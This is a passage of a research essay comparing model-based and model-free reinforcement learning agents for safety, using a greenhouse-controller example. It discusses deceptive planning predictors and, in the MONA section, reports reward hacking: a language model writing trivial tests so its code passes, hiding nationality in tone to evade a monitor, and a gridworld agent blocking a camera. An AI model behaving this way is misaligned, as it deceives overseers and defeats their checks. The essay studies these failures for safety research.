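The full method more than doubled DreamerV3's score against the squares, but the model-free agent scored even higher. Its image encoder learns as part of the policy and isn't trained to represent the background. On a harder task, getting a one-legged robot to stand up, only one of the method's three runs succeeded against the squares.

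The encoder penalty alone produced about three quarters of the gain, even though it uses no information from the policy or the reward. Policy weighting alone, without the averaging over objects, also did well against the squares, scoring 379, but it scored only 418 on the ordinary background, below unmodified DreamerV3. These comparisons are rough because there were so few runs, but they suggest that a designer can recover some wasted capacity without letting the policy influence the model.

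Policy weighting can also become circular. If the policy ignores the pressure gauge, the model stops learning about the gauge, so the policy cannot learn that the gauge matters. Hutson and colleagues therefore spread 10% of the weight evenly over the whole picture. They report that without some even weighting, an agent can get stuck with a bad policy and a bad model.

### Weighting situations and weighting outcomes

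A designer who weights the training data chooses what the model should predict well. Depending on how the designer sets the weights, this can also change what the model represents as true.

Suppose the controller makes separate estimates of how far the temperature falls overnight on frosty nights and on mild ones. Readings on similar nights have a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the controller has time to process 100 records. With 50 of each kind, both estimates have a standard error of 0.28 °C. Mistakes on frosty nights cost more money, so the grower might use 80 frosty records and 20 mild ones, which gives standard errors of 0.22 °C and 0.45 °C. Choosing the records this way changes the precision of each estimate but doesn't push either one up or down.

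The result is different if the weights depend on how the day turned out. Suppose a venting schedule earns €6 on the 20% of days when the sun comes out and €1 on the rest, for an average of €2. If each record counts in proportion to its profit, sunny days have a total weight of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 and dull days 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The model learns that the chance of sun is 60% and predicts an average profit of €4.

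One formula covers both cases. Let x be the situation and the action, y the outcome, p the true probability and w the weight. A sufficiently flexible model that maximises the weighted log-probability of its records will learn

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{w(x,y)\,p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} w(x,y')\,p(y' \mid x)}$$

If w depends only on x, it cancels, and the model learns the true probabilities. If w is higher for better outcomes, the model overestimates the probability of those outcomes.

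The cancellation requires a model with enough capacity to fit every situation separately. Suppose the controller must predict the same temperature drop for every night, although the temperature falls by 6 °C on frosty nights and 2 °C on mild ones. With equal weights, it predicts 4 °C. If frosty nights count four times as much, it predicts 5.2 °C, and its error on mild nights grows from 2 °C to 3.2 °C. Designers weight the data because the model's capacity is limited, and that same limit lets the weights distort its beliefs. At least this distortion doesn't favour predictions of good outcomes.

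Lambert and colleagues tried giving less weight to training records far from the best known path through the task. This helped the cart learn from small datasets, but it made results more variable on larger ones. Models trained only on records very close to the best path did badly, because the planner failed as soon as the cart strayed from it. The method also requires knowing the best path in advance.

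Training the model and the policy together can make the model weight outcomes by their reward. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train both on a single objective, which favours sequences of events that look realistic and bring high reward. They prove that in an environment with chance events, the model that does best on this objective assigns each sequence τ a probability proportional to p(τ)R(τ), its true probability times its total reward, as in the venting example, and so differs from the true model.

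The method corrects the reward so that this optimism doesn't mislead the policy. In the venting example, the correction multiplies each profit by the true probability of the weather divided by the model's. A sunny day then counts as 6 × 0.2/0.6 = €2 and a dull one as 1 × 0.8/0.4 = €2, so the planner gets the correct average. In longer tasks, the corrected score gives a lower bound on the logarithm of the true value, which can be loose. The guarantee also needs the true probabilities, which the method estimates by training a classifier to tell real transitions from imagined ones. If the classifier is wrong, the guarantee fails. Even a perfect correction protects only the planner, since a grower who read the model's forecasts would still see a 60% chance of sun.

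Hutson and colleagues' weights fall between the two cases. They depend partly on the picture the model has to reproduce, so the formula doesn't guarantee that they leave beliefs unchanged. However, they are based on how much the policy responds to each pixel rather than on how well things turned out. Their agent still isn't a separated agent, because the policy learned those responses from reward.

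### Models that are right only about value

A designer can go further and require the model to be right only about what planning uses. When a planner evaluates a situation, it adds the immediate reward to the discounted average value of the next state, a calculation known as a Bellman update. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent, for a given set of policies Π and a given set of value functions V, if

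$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in V$$

where the two operators are the Bellman updates under the two models.

For example, suppose a schedule is equally likely to lead to a ruined crop worth nothing or an excellent one worth €10. A simpler model that always predicts a mediocre crop worth €5 gives the same update, so training doesn't require the model to predict the crop correctly. If tomato prices then change so that an excellent crop is worth €20 and a mediocre one €6, the schedule is worth €10 on average, but the model's prediction gives a value of €6.

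Training a model for value equivalence can help when its capacity is limited. Grimm and colleagues prove that the most likely model in a restricted class may not be value equivalent to the true environment, even when another model in that class is. In their experiments on small navigation and control tasks, models trained for value equivalence mostly led to better policies than models trained for likelihood, especially when the models were small.

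They also show that every added policy or value function rules out some wrong models, and that only the true model remains if the sets are rich enough. With ten states and three actions, a transition model has 270 free parameters. If it has to give correct updates for all three actions and four independent value functions, at most 180 remain free. With ten value functions, none do. A designer could therefore choose a broad set of policies and value functions before training and never adjust it to suit the agent's plans. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) proposes a similar approach for evaluation, in which a "decision contract" declares the policies, value functions and outcomes for which a model has to be accurate. But a broad set uses up the model capacity that value equivalence was meant to save.

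In practice, a learned model tends to evaluate only a narrow set of policies accurately. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 20 or 30 MuZero agents on each of three games and tested how well the learned models, which predict reward and value instead of observations, could evaluate various policies. The models were generally not accurate enough, and their errors grew as the evaluated policy moved further from the one that had collected the data. MuZero still played well, partly because its search favours actions to which its learned policy already assigns high probability, and the model is more accurate for those. This weakens the search loop, but it also makes the planner less able to find anything new.

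Training on value can also bias a model towards certainty. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) analyse the kind of loss MuZero uses in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*. This loss compares the value of a state drawn from the model with the value of what really happened. Suppose a schedule produces the €10 crop 70% of the time and the worthless one otherwise, and the model predicts the good crop with probability q. The predicted and actual crops differ with probability 0.3q + 0.7(1 − q), and the squared difference in value is then 100, so the expected loss is 70 − 40q. This is lowest at q = 1, so the model learns that success is certain and overvalues the schedule by €3. If the true chance were 30%, it would learn that failure is certain and undervalue the schedule instead.

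The loss adds the variance of the model's predictions to its real error, so it penalises uncertainty even when that uncertainty is accurate. Voelcker and colleagues estimate this variance from several draws from the model and subtract it, which moves the best q back to 0.7. They recommend a separate, standard loss for learning the values themselves. Models that always predict a single next state, as MuZero's does, avoid the problem because they can predict a state worth exactly €7. Models that represent chance still performed better in some environments.

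Recent work continues in both directions. *Model What Matters* (2026) trains language agents to predict only selected parts of the next observation, each with its own weight, and adds this loss to the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, so prediction and reward share one objective. *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models* (Achituve, Dikstein and colleagues, 2026) instead allocates capacity by its usefulness for prediction. Its model packs the most predictive information into the first part of its internal state, and it achieved higher average success rates than a fixed-width version. This method saves capacity without using the reward, but it would probably not have helped the cheetah agent, because the coloured squares were perfectly predictable.

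### Planning inside a predictor

Keeping reward out of training doesn't determine what the predictor learns to do internally. Accurate prediction may require some kind of search, for example over possible explanations of the data. Byrnes expects this and doesn't find it alarming. If the predictor searches by a poor criterion, it makes bad forecasts until gradient descent corrects them.

Byrnes worries about a different kind of computation, in which a processing step occurs because of the effect it will have on the world outside the program. He argues that training on settled outcomes doesn't push a model towards this, where a push means that doing a little of something lowers the loss and doing more lowers it further. The greenhouse records don't change while the model is fitting them, so a model that began to consider how its calculations might affect the boiler wouldn't fit the records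 any better. Byrnes calls this part of his case a low-confidence hunch. He is much more confident that a predictor without any such computation would be safe. He also admits that the barrier isn't perfect, since some people who believe they live in a simulation try to influence whoever runs it, although nothing in their lives had rewarded this.

In the comments, Evan Hubinger replied that a model can try to change the world even if training never selected it for doing so. He expects deceptive models, which perform well in training while pursuing another aim, to arise mainly because they are simple. If the simplest program that predicts the records is a planner with its own aim, training may find it because it is short, regardless of its effects on the world.

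Byrnes finds this plausible for a robot that runs a factory, because the robot needs foresight to do its job, and the simplest way to use that foresight may be to attach it to some simple goal. But he argues that a predictor that couldn't plan in the real world would forecast just as well as one that could, and should be simpler. He then objects to his own argument, saying that planning may add almost no complexity to a system that can already model the world and search over strategies. Hubinger replies that this is basically his own objection.

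A small difference in simplicity could strongly affect whether training produces a planning predictor or a plain one. Suppose training favours short programs, and each extra bit of description halves a program's chances. The odds would then be about a million to one in favour of the planning predictor if it needed 20 fewer bits than the plain one, and about a million to one against it if it needed 20 more. A preference for simplicity could therefore be enough to make the bound in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* uninformative.

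Researchers could investigate this by training a predictor only on settled outcomes, then giving it an opportunity to make its later inputs easier to predict by distorting a present forecast. If Byrnes is right, the predictor should not distort the forecast, even when it can describe the consequences of doing so. Researchers could also examine its internal calculations for steps that depend on such consequences, and check whether these steps become more common as models improve. The main difficulty would be distinguishing a model that pursues a plan from one that accurately predicts what a scheming character would write. A plan that persisted across unrelated texts and characters would be stronger evidence for Hubinger's view.

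No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have settled the question this way. Planning and deception in current chatbots and software agents are poor evidence for either side, because these systems have usually had reinforcement learning after their predictive training, and that could have produced the planning. Byrnes is much more optimistic about world models that are not deep neural networks, because he thinks unintended calculations in them would be less likely to go unnoticed.

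### Designing a successor

A capable agent might also change the separation by rewriting its predictive model or building a new agent with a different design. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski connects this to "tiling", an agent's ability to approve of successors built like itself. He suspects that a separated agent can't tile, because its two parts serve different goals. He finds it odd that, if agents can't learn to act without a protected predictive part, an agent that removed that part would lose what had made it an agent.

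An agent with a single goal could still have a practical reason to keep its predictions accurate. In the example that introduced the stop-gradient, planning with the accurate model earned 50 cents and planning with the inflated one earned nothing. An agent that uses its own accurate model to compare the two as possible successors will pick the accurate one. Demski makes the related point that classical decision theory can justify holding beliefs by their usefulness for action.

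This reason protects only the accuracy that helps the agent's plans. If half of the predictor's computing time goes to forecasts that no plan uses, the agent would do better with a successor that drops them. It would be making the same trade as a designer who trains for value equivalence, except that the agent's utility would determine which forecasts to drop. A temperature forecast that the grower uses to check the agent might be among the first dropped.

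Demski also suggests that the two-level arrangement could be natural for a partial agent, one that doesn't optimise through all of its effects. The planner that left out the arrow from its model's parameters to utility is an example. It gains nothing by altering its own model, so the two goals never conflict. Demski conjectures that learning to act always requires a model and that having a model always makes an agent myopic in some way. If both were true, every learning agent would be partial to some degree. He says he doesn't believe this with high probability.

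A partial agent may not stay partial, however. Demski notes elsewhere that systems often have an incentive to make their own goals more consistent over time. A controller that counts only tonight's profit has no reason to spend anything on changing tomorrow's controller, but one that counts the next seven nights does, because tomorrow's controller will also count an eighth night and might sacrifice some of tomorrow's profit for it.

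A designer can block one form of this by having the planner treat its own future parameters as something it can't influence. But if the agent can also write the software for a second greenhouse, its planner treats that software as an ordinary part of the world. The designer would have to add the software to the list of protected variables before the agent thought of writing it.

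## Are model-based agents easier to constrain than model-free policies?

A designer can add a second greenhouse's software to a planner's list of protected variables only because the planner's model has variables. A model-free policy maps a thermometer reading straight to a boiler setting, so it has no such list. An explicit model makes an agent easier to check, but it is less clear that it makes the agent easier to constrain, because the planner can exploit the model's errors and some constraints work on policies without an explicit model.

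### Five differences

| | Separated agent | Model-free policy |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a training signal | Designers can keep reward out of the predictive model | Reward can reach every parameter, but designers can limit which later rewards count towards an action |
| Testing beliefs apart from the goal | Compare forecasts with held-out records | Infer beliefs from behaviour or from activity inside the network |
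| Inspecting plans before action | Possible if the planner produces an explicit plan in readable terms | Often only the next action is visible |
| Changing the reward | Score the same forecasts with the new reward | Retrain on new or relabelled experience |
| New weak points | Errors in the world model | Errors in learned value estimates or in the training simulator |

Testing the world model and the reward separately matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose the controller opens the vents on a freezing night. It may have predicted a mild night, or it may have predicted the cold correctly and had a reward that favoured cold air. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that planning derives a policy from a goal and a model, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model, and the paper's own method derives a model from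 a policy and a goal. A grower who has only the policy is missing both the goal and the model. An agent with a separate model and reward records its forecast, so she can compare it with what happened and see which of the two needs fixing.

A model-based agent's reward is also easier to change. Suppose a heavy heating schedule produces 10 kg of tomatoes for €12 of gas, and a light one produces 7 kg for €5. At €2 a kilo, the light schedule earns €9 and the heavy one €8. At €3 a kilo, the heavy schedule earns €18 and the light one €16. A planner whose model predicts yield and gas use can switch schedules the evening the price rises. A model-free policy trained at the old price keeps choosing the light schedule until further training changes it, which could take several crops. The grower can shorten the delay by recalculating the rewards in her old records if she logged yield and gas use separately.

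These advantages depend on what the model predicts. A MuZero-style model predicts profit directly, so a price change makes it outdated too. DreamerV3's actor outputs one action at a time, and its model forecasts compressed codes, so a grower would have no schedule of temperatures to approve. Even a readable plan is a weaker safeguard if the planner searches for plans that will pass inspection, because the planner then tends to select plans whose faults the inspector misses.

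### Assumptions in place of a model

Demski argues in *The Credit Assignment Problem* that model-free learning also depends on assumptions about the world, although nobody writes them down as a model. Many model-free methods judge a policy by running it many times in a simulator. He calls this "100% cheating" because the learner can do without a model only if its designer has a good one. Other methods divide experience into episodes, which he counts as a model in a loose sense because it makes a strong assumption about which actions caused which rewards.

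He looks for a theoretical method that avoids such assumptions and is as capable as the best model-based ideal. One candidate, by Glasmachers and Schmidhuber, tries every possible program as a policy and gives each one longer and longer trials. It works only in an ergodic environment, where the effects of earlier trials fade. Another of Schmidhuber's methods, which doesn't need an ergodic environment, compares a new policy's average reward with the lifetime average and goes back to the old policy if the new one scores lower.

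Demski points out that this method fails if rewards fall steadily for reasons outside the agent's control. Suppose rising gas prices reduce the grower's profit by €1 each week, from €99 in week 1 to €80 in week 20, for an average of €89.50. A new policy that earns €3 a week more than the old one would earn €82 in week 21, when the old policy would have earned €79. The method would still reject the new policy because €82 is below the average. A learner with a model of gas prices could recognise the improvement.

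Actor-critic methods are a common kind of model-free learning. Like DreamerV3, they have a critic that predicts future reward, but they don't learn to predict observations. The actor can still learn to choose actions that the critic overrates, much as a planner exploits errors in a world model.

Policy-gradient methods can work without a critic by crediting each reward to all the actions that came before it and letting the errors average out. Demski thinks this again requires ergodicity, though he isn't certain which assumptions are essential.

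A planner cannot search an assumption about episodes, so for the purposes of model exploitation the assumption is not a world model. But it is harder to check than a world model's predictions, because a wrong temperature forecast produces a prediction error the next morning, while a wrong episode boundary may only produce a policy that gets less reward than it could.

### Reading a world model out of a policy

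A model-free policy may also contain a world model that nobody put there. Richens and colleagues prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals over many steps must have learned to predict its environment, and that its choices reveal those predictions. They assume the following:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities stay constant, and every state is reachable from every other.
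- The agent observes the state fully, and its policy contains no randomness.
- The agent accepts goals as inputs. A goal of depth n is a sequence of at most n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences.
- On every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the estimate reconstructed from the policy. For n greater than 1, the theorem gives

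$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The reconstruction works by offering the agent choices between incompatible goals. Suppose that opening the vents in a certain situation leads to a cold reading 30% of the time. An experimenter gives the agent two buttons. After pressing either one, the agent must open the vents in that situation 50 times. The goal is at most k cold readings if it pressed the left button, and more than k if it pressed the right. An ideal agent presses the button whose goal it is more likely to achieve, which is the right one up to k = 14 and the left one from k = 15. The experimenter can therefore estimate the probability of a cold reading from the switching point, as 15 out of 50, or 30%.

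For an agent that achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the bound gives these maximum errors:

| Goal depth | True probability 0.3 | True probability 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.015 |
| 101 | 0.068 | 0.0047 |
| 1,001 | 0.022 | 0.0015 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one would reveal the 30% probability to within 0.065 at a depth of 1,001. But at the same depth, the 90% agent's error on an event with probability 0.001 can be larger than that probability. It could therefore be highly competent without having learned that a vent jams one time in a thousand, and safety often depends on such rare events.

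The theorem requires that the agent can return to every state, so it doesn't cover a greenhouse whose pipes can burst permanently. It also guarantees nothing for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for every goal it must reach in the next step, but whose policy contains no information about the transition probabilities.

They tested the reconstruction in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The reconstructed models still had a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents had learned to handle.

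Two papers relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and don't observe the full state, and requires them to be competent at fewer goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the condition on every goal with a limit on average regret, where regret is the fraction of the best achievable success rate that the agent loses.

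Nayebi turns prediction into betting. An agent bets on whether some later observation will occur after a fixed series of actions. If the better bet wins with probability ½ + m and the agent chooses the worse one with probability w, its regret is

$$\delta = w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

If the chance of a cold reading is 80%, m is 0.3, so an agent with a regret of 3% bets the wrong way 4% of the time. If the chance is 51%, an agent that bets by tossing a coin has a regret of only about 2%. An agent with low regret must therefore distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, but it can still get close calls wrong.

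It also forces the agent to remember. The thermometer might show 12 °C at the end of an evening whether the boiler was on or off. If the likely readings an hour later differ, an agent that treats the two evenings alike will bet badly on at least one of them.

An agent that bets perfectly will bet on cold whether the chance of cold is 60% or 90%, so its bets don't reveal the exact probability. Nayebi therefore offers the agent a choice between the bet and a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. Suppose there are ten tickets, with chances running from 5% to 95%. If the chance of cold is 72%, the agent should prefer the bet to the seven worst tickets, which gives an estimate of 70%. For K tickets and an average regret of δ̄, the mean squared error of the estimates is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). With ten tickets and a regret of 1%, the typical error can be as large as 15 percentage points.

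### What reward alone teaches

Several safety proposals need an accurate world model to check an agent's plans. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting one from the agent itself, since the extracted model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable. They leave scalable methods to future work. Nayebi notes that the number of test goals in their proof grows in proportion to n|A||S|², where n is the number of steps in a goal, |A| the number of actions and |S| the number of states. For 50-step goals and five actions, this is about 100,000 test goals with 20 states and about 250 million with 1,000 states. The agent must also do its best on the test goals, because deliberately failing some of them would make its answers misleading.

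The theorem proves that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, but not that any part of the network stores a model or that the agent plans with one. A designer therefore has no separate component to freeze, copy or train on accuracy alone, and she can't give the planner an altered decision model, such as one in which tonight's readings don't affect tomorrow's choices.

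Training on reward won't necessarily make the hidden model too optimistic. In the example that introduced the stop-gradient, the single optimiser made its model too optimistic because it was rewarded for predicted profit. A model-free policy that learns in a real greenhouse is rewarded only for the profit it receives, so training tends to correct false beliefs that lower its reward, but there is no pressure to correct the rest. If reward depends on a thermometer that the controller can heat, a false belief about the crop's temperature may not lower the reward. Nayebi's bets wouldn't reveal that belief either, because they concern only future observations.

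An older experiment shows how uneven such a model can be. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, trained an agent to swing a pole upright on a moving cart while hiding most of its observations. When the agent couldn't see the cart, a small network calculated a substitute observation from the previous observation and action. Training adjusted this network and the policy only to increase reward, not to make the substitutes accurate. The agent still solved the task when it saw the real cart on only 10% of steps, and solved it half the time at 5%.

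Freeman and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the network and moved them to the real task. The best one swung the pole up but balanced it only briefly. In one network's simulation, the pole came to rest at a tilt. The original policy hadn't needed an accurate model of balancing, because it could balance the pole with occasional observations of the real cart. In runs where the agent observed the cart more often, the network never learned the dynamics.

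In a greenhouse, a model like this would be accurate about whatever the policy needed to know to earn its reward but could not observe directly. A grower might want to check different predictions, such as how cold the far corner gets. Freeman and colleagues at least knew which network contained the model, because they had put it there.

### Constraining a policy through its horizon

A designer who can't find a policy's model can still control what training rewards. Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA, credits each action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later:

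$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add the rewards the agent later receives. In MONA, the overseer gives approval without seeing what the action leads to, so the agent can learn long plans only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer.

Suppose drawing a thermal screen around the thermometer in the afternoon costs €1 in lost light. That night, a single hot pipe can keep the screened thermometer warm, which saves €5 in gas while the plants freeze. Under ordinary training, the net reward for drawing the screen is €4. Under MONA, it is −€1 plus the grower's approval, and she gives none if she sees no use for the screen, so she doesn't need to know about the trick. But if the screen is already drawn for some other reason, the agent is rewarded immediately for running the pipe hot, and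 MONA doesn't prevent that.

Farquhar and colleagues, who introduced MONA in 2025, tested it in three settings where cheating takes at least two steps. In two of them the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model:

- **Programming.** The model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. An evaluator scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by programs that passed them and did not solve the problem. With MONA it earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.
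- **Loans.** The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never objected. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.
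- **A camera.** An agent in a gridworld should push one box into a hole, where a camera sees it and ends the episode. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then scored with both. The MONA agent pushed in a single box.

Farquhar and colleagues produced the camera result with value iteration, which calculates a policy from the known rules of the environment, rather than with a model-free learner. An appendix repeats the test with a neural network trained on reward. MONA, which limits the consequences that count, can therefore be applied to either kind of agent.

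*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the data released for the neural-network version. After ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and did the intended task in 7.7%. With MONA and perfect approval, it cheated in none and did the intended task in 99.9%. The perfect approval was calculated using prior knowledge of how the task should be done, which a real overseer would not have.

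Heath then replaced it with approval from classifiers trained to recognise intended behaviour and cheating. The best agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. It may not have trained long enough to learn to cheat, so the result is weak evidence about what longer training would do.

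Approval must also stay independent of real outcomes. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval of each rewritten application on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from it. The model soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy. An overseer's approval is a prediction about the future, so MONA fits Demski's view that learning to act requires some source of predictions. But unlike a critic, the overseer must not learn those predictions from the results of the agent's own actions.

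The drawback of MONA is that the agent can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, a surprising and brilliant move by the Go program AlphaGo, which MONA would probably never have found. Similarly, a grower might withhold approval from a strange night-time schedule that would have doubled her crop. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think monitoring and correcting the reward are usually enough. MONA also doesn't remove the incentive to mislead the overseer within a single step, and the Q-learning failures in the prisoner's dilemma show that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour on its own.

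None of these experiments compares a separated agent with a model-free policy under the same faulty reward. Farquhar and colleagues compare two ways of training the same agent. Hutson and colleagues ran a model-free agent alongside DreamerV3, but they tested whether an irrelevant background would distract it, not whether it would exploit a faulty reward. A direct test would give both kinds of agent the same greenhouse, the same amount of experience and a thermometer they could heat. It would measure how often each learned to heat the thermometer, with and without myopic training.

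### Where language-model agents fit

Language-model agents fall between model-based agents and model-free policies. Developers train a network to predict text, then train the same network on reward. Heath describes training from human feedback as the dominant paradigm for aligning large models, and Farquhar and colleagues write that developers increasingly use multi-step reinforcement learning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) treats language models as implicit world models. These agents are not strictly model-free, because they learned to predict observations in the form of text, but their world model isn't separate from their policy, because reward changes the parameters that make the predictions.

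The lack of separation matters more for constraining these agents. A grower can ask such an agent to predict what will happen if the vents stay open, but reward has also shaped the network that makes the prediction. She can read its written plan, but the loan experiment shows that innocent-looking text can carry a hidden signal. Changing the goal is easier than with most model-free policies because she can write a new instruction, though habits from reward training may remain.

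Developers could restore part of the separation by keeping a frozen copy of the network from before reward training. They could use the copy to predict the results of the agent's plans and investigate where its predictions differ from the agent's. Later rewards couldn't change the copy, but it would lack everything the agent had learned since, so some of the differences would be the copy's mistakes. If developers trained the agent to make plans that the copy scored highly, the agent could learn to exploit those mistakes.
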